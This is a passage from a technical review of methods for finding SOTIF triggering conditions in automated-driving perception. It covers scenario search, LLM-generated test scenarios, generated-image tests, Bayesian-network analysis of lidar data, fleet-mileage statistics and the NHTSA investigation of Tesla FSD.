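The method produced 87 conditions for a self-driving road sweeper. The researchers tested 20 of them in the field, and eight led to risky behaviour. This is evidence that the method finds real problems, but many plausible candidates may be harmless to a particular vehicle, at least at the tested intensity.

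Xing and colleagues consider it impractical to analyse the recognition algorithm theoretically. They rely on general image features such as colour, texture and shape for that stage. The ontology is therefore most specific about sensor physics and least specific about the learned detector. It could easily miss a reliance on crosswalks like the one SAIA found in YOLOv8.

More recent work makes the experts' task more systematic. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describes workshops in which experts go through a driving scenario, derive hazardous manoeuvres and look for conditions that could cause them. Zhu distinguishes between a factor's presence or absence, its behaviour and its interaction with other factors. Wan (2025), in *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, presents a tool that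 generates triggering conditions from an ontology, and states that no mature method yet exists for identifying them systematically.

### From a list to a test

Sometimes engineers can calculate when a listed condition becomes dangerous. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* examines a robot vehicle that brakes when its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, detects an obstacle. The distance it needs is

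d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where v is the speed, ρ the reaction time, a the highest acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s², the vehicle needs about 40 m. Heavy snow is therefore dangerous if it reduces the lidar's range to less than 40 m.

Suppose snow reduces the lidar's range to 50 m, which is enough on a dry road. If a slippery surface also halves the braking deceleration, the vehicle needs about 65 m to stop and hits the obstacle. With its full lidar range, it might have stopped in time on the same surface. In their first round of analysis, the researchers add only one condition at a time to make the cause easier to identify, so they would miss this combination.

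*Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* proposes running a matrix of simulated tests for conditions that nobody can calculate. Engineers compare the results with the function's normal performance to confirm which candidates are triggering conditions and at what intensity they start to affect the function.

### How an automated search works

A complete matrix soon becomes too large. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 scenes, which would take 69 days at one minute each. One remedy is to find out early which parameters matter. ASAM's *Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from a standards body for automotive testing, recommends a sensitivity analysis before engineers create scenario variants.

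An automated search goes further and uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenes. It needs four things:

- **Parameters**, such as the sun's height and direction, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian steps onto the road.
- **A simulator** that renders the scene, runs the detector and moves the car.
- **A measure of danger**, such as the time to collision, which is the distance to the pedestrian divided by the speed at which the car is approaching. At 20 m and 10 m/s, it is 2 s.
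- **An optimiser** that chooses new settings.

The optimiser can be a genetic algorithm like SEDE's, but it searches for scenes with short times to collision rather than images that resemble a cluster of known errors. Twenty rounds of 50 scenes take 1,000 runs, or about 17 hours.

Because the search measures danger for the whole vehicle, it does not count a missed detection that tracking corrects. But it can converge on scenes that no car could handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out two metres ahead. Engineers have to exclude these scenes, for example by checking whether a car with perfect perception could have stopped.

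The search concentrates on dangerous settings, so the share of collisions among its scenes is not an accident rate. A dangerous scene alone is not enough to identify the setting responsible, so engineers can change one setting at a time or apply a causal model to a large set of simulated runs. *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions* (Neurohr, 2023) outlines the second approach with data from the driving simulator CARLA.

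### Language models that write scenarios

A genetic algorithm changes settings without any knowledge of what they represent. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) use language models instead, which can draw on general knowledge about what makes a scene difficult. They tested the framework on a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. It detects obstacles with seven lidar beams, none of which points backwards. Everything runs on one laptop:

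1. One language model receives descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements. It writes four scenarios at a time, each with coordinates and a short description.
2. A different language model criticises them and the first one revises them. When the researchers used the same model for both tasks, it was biased towards its own work.
3. The simulator runs each scenario 50 times.
4. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, the language model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise it has to write something different from its recent ones.

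To connect the results to Clause 7, the researchers define a scenario θ as a triggering condition by

TC(θ) = 1 if g(t) < 0 at any time t during the run

where g is a safety margin, for example the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle minus the required minimum. If the minimum is 0.5 m and the robot comes within 0.3 m, g is −0.2 m and the scenario counts.

This definition is broader than the one in ISO 21448 because it applies to the whole scenario instead of the specific circumstance responsible for the failure. To narrow down the cause, Hodge and colleagues look for themes that recur in the descriptions of failed scenarios. One entry in their hazard report links dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point to a planner that oscillates and a robot that gets stuck.

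The robot completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in two sets of 512 random scenarios each. It completed fewer runs and had more collisions in the 512 scenarios from the language models.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the language models arranged the obstacles better. They usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. The random scenarios had 1 to 10 or 5 to 10 obstacles and 1 to 20 tiles. A random baseline that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been fairer.

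The number of tiles may also explain why the robot typically earned a higher reward in the language models' scenarios even though it failed more often, which puzzled the researchers. Each correct tile earns one point, so a scenario with 20 tiles offers more points than one with fewer.

The table shows the three scenarios with the lowest rewards and the one with the highest, with totals over 50 runs.

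| Scenario | Average reward | Collisions | Timeouts | Wrong tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster near the start, revised | −105.8 | 89 | 15 | 7 |
| Cluster near the start, original | −42.9 | 144 | 2 | 5 |
| Fewer obstacles near the centre | −40.2 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Obstacles blocking direct routes | 19.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The descriptions do not reliably explain why the robot failed. According to its description, the revised scenario has fewer obstacles near the start to reduce crashes. Collisions fell, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15 and the reward became much worse. The language model writes each description before the simulation, so the text reflects a plan rather than the cause of the failure. Hodge and colleagues did not save the detailed logs that could have helped them identify that cause.

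The framework finds failures that nobody specified in advance, but they come from new arrangements of listed objects. The researchers note that the same format could include weather and scenery. It is unknown whether the framework would work as well for a car with a camera, since the tested robot had no camera and none of the obstacles moved on their own.

### Rare combinations in generated images

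For cameras, an image generator can replace the simulator. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method developed at the car supplier Bosch. PromptAttack fills a sentence template with attributes, generates images from the sentence and checks how a classifier labels them.

In one experiment, the template described a minivan by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. This gave 18,720 combinations, of which PromptAttack tested 1,230, chosen so that every combination of values for any three attributes appeared at least once. For example, "rear view", "orange" and "forest" had to appear together in at least one sentence, but not with every size and every kind of weather. With 16 images per sentence, the experiment needed 19,680 images instead of almost 300,000.

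PromptAttack found that one classifier mistook a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for a snowplough in 300 of 1,000 images. The classifier still recognised the minivan when only one attribute differed from an ordinary picture. The researchers suggest that the combination misleads the classifier because snowploughs are more often orange and more often photographed in snow, and because a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing. A search limited to pairs of attributes, like the Systematic Weakness Detector's, could have missed this combination.

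The error rates in generated images did not carry over to real ones. The ConvNeXt-B classifier mistook only 1% of the generated minivans for snowploughs, but it made the same mistake on six of 16 matching photographs. The set of photographs is small and the researchers selected it partly by hand, so it confirms that the weakness exists outside generated images but is little help in estimating its size.

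Metzen and colleagues also point out that the generator may draw something other than the requested object, so that a correct classification is counted as an error. Some conditions, particularly geometric ones, are also difficult to describe in a prompt. "Low sun" is easy to write, but a generator may not place the sun six degrees above the road and directly behind the pedestrian's head.

### Noise limits for different driving tasks

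Engineers can also keep the scene fixed and vary only the image quality. *When and How Severely* adds increasing noise, up to level 70, to real driving clips and measures how far the path planned by Alpamayo R1, an NVIDIA driving model, departs from the recorded one. The limit for each driving task is the highest tested noise level at which the average error stays less than 15% above its value on clean images.

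| Driving task | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | Severe deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |

The last column gives the share of cases with very large changes in the planned path, out of all cases in which noise, fog or a change in brightness altered the model's stated reason.

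Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a single limit of 50 for all tasks is too cautious for four of the six. The evidence is weak because the intervals overlap and, at a noise level of 70, the pooled clips exceeded the permitted error by only 5 mm (2.214 m against 2.209 m). The 15% margin also allows a larger increase in error in tasks where the model is already less accurate, about 0.37 m at stop signals compared with 0.20 m in lane keeping.

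The difference in severity is more convincing. Failures at stop signals were about four times as likely to be severe as those in lane keeping, probably because a wrong decision to stop or go changes the whole path. A search for only the lowest noise level at which a failure occurs would miss this difference. However, the researchers had no collision data, so they could not show that severe deviations are dangerous.

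### Measuring conditions that are already known

PeSOTIF contains 1,126 road images chosen because they are difficult for perception systems. Some show natural problems such as rain, snow or poor light, some contain artificial disturbances such as synthetic glare, and others show unusual objects such as overturned trucks. Engineers can use the dataset to measure how well a detector performs in conditions already known to be difficult.

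*A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general-purpose vision-language models and two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and RT-DETRv4, on these images. The best of the ten, Gemini 3, found more objects than either detector and had the highest average precision (0.695) when a box only had to match the true one roughly. On a stricter measure that rewards exact boxes, it scored 0.407, slightly below RT-DETRv4's 0.420.

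This ranking depended on rulers that the researchers had drawn along two edges of the images to help the vision-language models state positions. Without the rulers, Gemini 3's precision fell to 0.525 and RT-DETRv4 led on every measure. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The difference between natural and artificial disturbances matters more for triggering conditions. Gemini 3 had the highest precision on the natural ones and YOLOv5 on the artificial ones, so a test with synthetic glare may favour the wrong detector. Zhou and colleagues also report scores for whole groups of images, not for glare or rain separately. Without a clear-weather version of each scene, nobody can tell how many misses the weather caused.

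### What search and expert analysis can establish

Neither scenario search nor expert analysis needs previously observed errors. Experts can begin before a detector exists, and once it does, a search can find errors by testing the detector.

Experts can think of a factor missing from a given list, such as dirt on the vehicle, but cannot tell how the network will react to it. An automated search can find harmful combinations of factors and measure their effects but, like SEDE, it can vary only the simulator's settings. An image generator may add details that are not in the prompt, but PromptAttack would attribute any resulting errors to the prompt's attributes.

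Both approaches describe conditions in words or numbers that a test engineer can use. A simulator also lets the engineer test causes directly, but the results apply only to the simulated sensor. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* notes that real sensors interact with their environment in ways that are hard to simulate, and describes real-world tests as indispensable.

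A simulation of the whole car can show whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision, but engineers have to use driving data to estimate how often the triggering condition occurs.

### Where an explanation could steer the search

An explanation could suggest new parameters for the scenario search. For example, if it indicates that the model relies on crosswalks, engineers can add "crosswalk present" to the simulator and let the search combine it with sun height and clothing. This would help most in the learned part of perception, where the ontology of Xing and colleagues is weakest.

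An explanation could also give the optimiser an earlier signal. A missing box is a yes-or-no result that doesn't show whether the detector was close to failing, but a falling score for "leg" or "head" might. The detector's own confidence score may give the same signal with less effort, so an explanation would have to improve on it to be useful.

Driving models that output reasons for their decisions offer another possible signal. In the data behind *When and How Severely*, the planned path changed 5.3 times as much on average when a disturbance altered the model's reason as when it did not. But the amount of text that changed was practically uncorrelated with the size of the path change (−0.03). An optimiser could use a changed reason to flag a possible failure, but not to measure progress towards a severe one.

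There is still little evidence that explanations make a search for triggering conditions more productive. Hodge and colleagues compared their framework only with random scenarios, and PromptAttack uses no explanations. SEDE uses heatmaps to guide its search, but its developers compared it with other genetic algorithms, not with a search that ignores heatmaps. XMutant uses explanations to generate tests, so the general idea is not new.

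To test directly whether explanations help, researchers could run two searches with the same detector, simulator and number of runs, and use explanations in only one. They would then count the distinct triggering conditions that each search found and a controlled test confirmed. To cover factors missing from the initial search parameters, they could deliberately make the detector vulnerable to one, such as salt on the windscreen, and see whether the explanations lead anyone to add it.

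## Driving data and field monitoring

Cars on real roads also encounter conditions that nobody has built into a simulator, such as a film of salt on the windscreen. But a fleet may well record its perception system missing a pedestrian through a salty windscreen without anyone looking at the clip. Engineers who search driving data therefore have to decide which recordings to examine and how many kilometres of driving are enough.

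### Scenes that the experts' model explains badly

In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), most of them at the car supplier Bosch, propose a way to choose the recordings. Experts build a statistical model from what they know, then look at the scenes the model explains badly.

The model is a Bayesian network, a graph with arrows from influences to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. In the case study, two experts drew the graph for a lidar system that detects cars. Weather affects the road surface and the light, and these affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (a car partly outside the sensor's field of view) affect whether the detector misses a car.

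The probabilities come from labelled recordings. For an outcome x under circumstances u,

P(x | u) = (number of cars with both u and x) / (number of cars with u)

Suppose 1,000 cars in the training recordings were fully visible and free of reflections, and the detector missed 20 of them. The table then gives a probability of 2% for a miss and 98% for a detection. The search uses a separate set of test recordings:

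1. For each car, a program looks up the probability of what actually happened.
2. It calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of training cars whose outcome was at least as improbable. If only 1% of the training outcomes had a probability of 2% or less, a miss with that probability has a p-value of about 0.01.
3. A car counts as surprising if its p-value is below 0.05. The program selects every scene in which more than 5% of the cars are surprising.
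4. Experts look at the selected scenes. They either name a condition that the graph lacks or put the scene down to chance.
5. They add the new condition to the graph, recalculate the tables and repeat the test. If the program now selects fewer scenes, the larger graph fits the data better, and the experts decide whether to keep the condition.

The Systematic Weakness Detector ranks attributes by error rate, so well-known problems such as occlusion may rank highest. Here, the model already accounts for occlusion, so the experts can focus on the errors it doesn't explain.

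The threshold is low, however, so some scenes exceed it by chance. Chance alone would make about 5% of the cars surprising, and in a scene with ten cars, one surprising car is enough. The program also selects scenes in which the detector found a car it would normally miss, which doesn't help find a triggering condition.

### Dense traffic and cars on a trailer

Adee and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a car with four lidar sensors on its roof, driven mostly on European motorways. They give the dataset's size as about 20,000 instances in one place and just over 200,000 in another. They repeatedly split the data at random, using 80% to learn the tables and 20% for testing.

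On average, the program selected 3.7% of the test scenes, few enough for people to inspect. The experts examined 62 scenes that it had selected because of surprising misses or detections, and found a possible new condition in 33 of them. They mentioned dense traffic and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, whether the vehicle was parked or moving 11 times, and cars loaded on a trailer five times. Eight mentions concerned labelling errors, which are useful to find but are not triggering conditions.

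The researchers then changed the graph and counted the selected scenes again:

| Change to the graph | Change in selected scenes | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Type of road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Parked or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
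| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The result for the type of road is inconclusive because only 863 data points came from urban roads, against 199,645 from motorways.

Traffic density is a plausible cause, since cars in dense traffic hide each other. It was missing from the graph, but the engineers already knew about it. The paper's introduction mentions it as a possible influence on lidar, and the recordings had labels for it.

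Cars on a trailer are a better example of an unlisted factor. The experts noticed them because they looked at the scenes instead of a table of attributes. The recordings had no labels for such cars, so the researchers could not repeat the test with them. Cars on a trailer therefore remain a candidate condition.

An engineer also can't tell from a drop in the number of selected scenes how much dense traffic raises the miss rate. The number may partly depend on how finely the tables divide the data. An irrelevant variable should make little difference, yet adding "parked or moving" increased the number by 29%. Adee's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, comes closer to a usable figure by mapping the probability of a miss in cells of 20 by 10 metres around the car for different levels of traffic.

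Adee and colleagues acknowledge that an unrecorded third factor could explain the apparent effect of traffic density. They also assume that rare conditions occur in the test recordings but not in the training recordings, which dividing the recordings at random cannot ensure.

### How far a car has to drive

The method can only select a scene that somebody has recorded. Suppose a car meets a certain condition once per 100,000 km on average. If the meetings are independent and their average rate is constant, the probability of not meeting the condition in d kilometres is

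P(no meeting) = e^(−d / 100,000)

If a condition occurs once every 100,000 km on average, the probability of driving d km without meeting it falls to 5% when d = 100,000 · ln 20, or about 300,000 km. A 95% chance of meeting the condition at least once therefore requires driving about three times the average distance between occurrences.

A car may encounter a triggering condition without a failure if the detector usually copes with it. If the condition occurs once per 100,000 km and the detector fails in one encounter out of ten, failures occur on average once per million kilometres. Recording at least one failure with 95% probability then takes about 3 million km, which a thousand cars each driving 50 km a day cover in 60 days.

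The assumptions are optimistic. Salt on the windscreen is a winter problem, so a fleet could drive 3 million km in summer without encountering it. A thousand cars in one city are also exposed to the same low sun on the same evening, so their data vary much less than data from a thousand separate evenings would. The calculation also assumes that someone notices the failure.

A single failure doesn't establish a triggering condition. In 3 million km, the fleet encounters the condition about 30 times and the detector fails about three times. If the detector's normal failure rate is 2%, three or more failures in 30 encounters would occur by chance about 2% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for a condition the engineers already suspected. But if they check 50 conditions this way, they should expect about one to look equally bad by chance.

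### Estimating what is still missing

The distance calculation needs an assumed rate, which nobody can supply for an unknown condition. The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of conditions a team has seen only once to estimate how often it will meet new ones.

Suppose engineers sort 2,000 recorded events, such as sudden braking, by the condition responsible, and 60 of the conditions occur exactly once. The estimate is

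P(next event involves an unseen condition) ≈ 60 / 2,000 = 3%

To see why, suppose a team has seen all but one of the 2,000 events, with the one left out chosen at random. The chance that that event's condition would be new to the team is 60 in 2,000, or 3%. About 30 of the next 1,000 events should therefore have conditions not found in the first 2,000.

The estimate gives the combined frequency of the unseen conditions, but not how many there are or whether any of them is dangerous. It is valid only if future events come from the same kind of driving, so 2,000 events from motorways can't be used to estimate the frequency of unseen conditions on city streets.

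The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the events. Dividing rain into five intensities will raise it, because more conditions will occur only once. Grouping every puzzling event under "poor visibility" will lower it, even though people have learned nothing new about those events.

The lidar case shows how misleading this can be. The experts mentioned possible conditions 90 times in the 62 scenes, and only one condition, a divider on the road, came up just once. The estimate would be 1/90, or about 1%, which makes the list look nearly complete. But they found no explanation for 29 scenes. If each of these involved its own unrecognised condition, the estimate would be 30/119, or 25%. Neither figure is reliable, because several mentions can come from one scene, but the large difference shows that the estimate depends heavily on how the unexplained scenes are counted.

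### Whether a target still holds in the rain

Once engineers have named a condition, they need enough recordings to measure its effect. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (October 2026), Patel and Jung ask whether a lidar detector that meets a performance target under one condition still meets it under another.

The detector consists of four separately trained neural networks. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks' boxes differ in position and size, and by how low their confidence scores are for the presence of a car. The system discards detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The target is that, on average, no more than a set share of the remaining detections in each frame are wrong, for example 1%.

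The researchers chose a threshold under one condition and applied it unchanged under another. The conditions differed in distance (near or far), weather (clear or rain), or public driving dataset (KITTI or nuScenes, each with its own detector). For each case, a statistical test has three main outcomes: the data show that the target holds, show that it doesn't, or are insufficient to decide.

The minimum amount of data follows from the same reasoning as the driving distance. Suppose the true share of wrong detections is just above the limit α, and each recording is either free of errors or entirely wrong. Then n independent recordings are all free of errors with a probability of about (1 − α)ⁿ. To make this probability no larger than δ, the engineers need

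n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For a limit of 1% and δ = 5%, choosing a threshold takes at least n = 299 recordings. Testing it takes another 368, because Patel and Jung allow an error probability of only 2.5% for the test. Any recording with a wrong detection raises these numbers.

The need for independence makes this requirement hard to meet. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds and contains around 40 labelled frames, which show much the same cars on the same wet road. Patel and Jung therefore argue that a scene should count as one unit unless someone can show that its frames are independent. Only 24 of the 150 scenes in the part of nuScenes they used show rain in daylight. A 1% limit needs at least 667 rain scenes, 299 to choose the threshold and 368 to test it.

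At 20 seconds each, 667 scenes amount to less than four hours of driving, but they must come from hundreds of separate occasions. Each condition also needs its own 667 scenes, so ten conditions would need 6,670, and all 45 pairs of these conditions would need another 30,015.

The test reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases when the researchers counted every frame as independent, but in only five cases when they counted whole recordings instead. All five decisions were positive, but only for a lenient 10% limit included for exploration. The data could not show that any threshold met the 1% limit.

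The frame-based results are still useful as a warning, because at the 10% limit, thresholds chosen at near distance or in clear weather often failed at far distance or in rain. The table shows how the detections changed. "Separation" is the probability that a random wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Change of condition | Separation | Share of wrong detections before discarding |
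|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The uncertainty score separated right from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather, so an engineer who checked only this measure would have seen no problem. But with the threshold chosen in clear weather, the average share of wrong detections in a frame rose from 9% to 17%, because there were more wrong detections before the threshold was applied and they were spread differently over the frames. Rain may not be the cause, since the rainy scenes also differed in location and traffic.

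Even the transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit in the frame-based test kept at most 29% of the correct detections, so the system would avoid false alarms by ignoring most of the cars it had found. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects. Their test also can't be used to discover triggering conditions, because someone has to sort the recordings into "rain" and "clear" first.

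### Choosing which seconds to keep

Engineers can collect rain scenes by sending cars out when rain is forecast. Patel and Jung note that recording a rare condition more often than it occurs in operation supplies the data needed to test it. For a condition that nobody has identified yet, the cars need another signal to select which video to keep, because a fleet produces far more than anyone can store or label.

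One option is a written trigger, a rule for when the car saves a clip. A rule can describe a condition, such as "the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon and straight ahead". This collects examples of a factor already on the list. A rule can also describe a symptom, such as "the driver brakes hard while the detector reports an empty road". This could catch a pedestrian missed through a salty windscreen even if salt was not on the list.

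Symptom rules depend on someone or something reacting to the error. If the camera system and the driver both overlook a pedestrian, and the pedestrian steps back in time, nobody brakes suddenly and the car saves no clip. A second sensor can help. For example, the car can save a clip whenever radar tracks an object that the camera system doesn't report. But heavy spray could impair both sensors at once.

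Another option is a failure predictor, which estimates from the image or the detector's internal signals whether the detector's output is likely to be wrong. Disagreement among several networks, as in Patel and Jung's detector, could serve this purpose. They suggest investigating whether monitoring their uncertainty scores, which needs no labels, could detect changes like those they found in rain.

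Such a monitor would overlook some missed objects. Patel and Jung's detector calculates an uncertainty score only if at least three of its four networks find the same object. A recording system could use a looser rule and save a clip even if only one network finds a pedestrian. But if low sun hides the pedestrian from all four networks, their outputs agree and the system would not save the clip.

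When failures are rare, even an accurate predictor mostly flags harmless clips. Suppose the detector fails in one clip out of 10,000, and the predictor flags 80% of the failures and 1% of the other clips. A million clips would contain about 100 failures. The fleet would save about 80 of them and about 10,000 clips without a failure, so fewer than 1% of the saved clips would show a failure. People would still only have to check about 10,000 clips instead of a million.

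The 20 failures that the predictor misses may matter most. A predictor trained on earlier failures will probably be worst at detecting new kinds, which are the ones a search for unknown conditions is meant to find.

Selected clips also can't show how common a condition is. If a rule favours low sun, low sun will be frequent among the saved clips regardless of how often it occurs on the road, and a Good–Turing estimate will apply only to events that set off a rule. Engineers therefore also need a random sample of ordinary driving. It will contain few failures, but it shows how often each condition occurs and occasionally reveals what the rules miss.

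### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The US investigation of Tesla's FSD shows how slowly field evidence can accumulate, even from a very large fleet. FSD's degradation detection system is in effect an onboard failure predictor, which is supposed to detect when camera visibility is no longer good enough and warn the driver.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash in reduced visibility with FSD in use |
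| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the degradation detection system, a day after reporting the crash |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens an investigation of four crashes, covering about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis, with nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests for information |
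| 12 August 2026 | Deadline for Tesla's reply |

In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by March 2026, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes.

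Glare, fog and dust are on any reasonable list of triggering conditions for a camera. The crashes revealed how these conditions affected this particular system, including its apparent failure to detect its own loss of visibility.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD in use. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In March 2026, it was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

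NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes a post in which Tesla says its worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, the fleet covers 300,000 km in about 80 seconds, so it should almost continuously meet a condition that occurs once per 100,000 km. Tesla concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare, but this doesn't follow, because the figure covers the whole fleet, not only cars using FSD, and meeting a condition is useful only if the company records the failure, recognises the cause and corrects it. If labelling problems make even crashes hard to identify, a missed pedestrian is much easier to overlook when there is no crash.

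The agency also cannot estimate the risk from nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove. The July letter asks for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. To estimate how dangerous glare is, the agency would also need to know how much of that distance the cars drove in glare.

Several other requests resemble the questions that a SOTIF analysis should answer before a car goes on sale. NHTSA asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the "Vision Failsafe" function, and how often each version raised false alarms or missed a problem. Another request is for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of relying on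 cameras alone.

One request is for Tesla to describe the reduced-visibility conditions that the system cannot recognise, but Tesla can describe only those it has already identified. The letter also limits "reduced visibility" to circumstances that the car cannot clear, and gives rain that the wipers can remove as an example of what the car may be able to clear. A film of salt that washer fluid removes might therefore fall outside the investigation, even if it contributed to a crash.

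The investigation was apparently still open in early December 2026, more than three years after the fatal crash, with no recall announced. The agency had not published a conclusion about whether the degradation detection system is defective.
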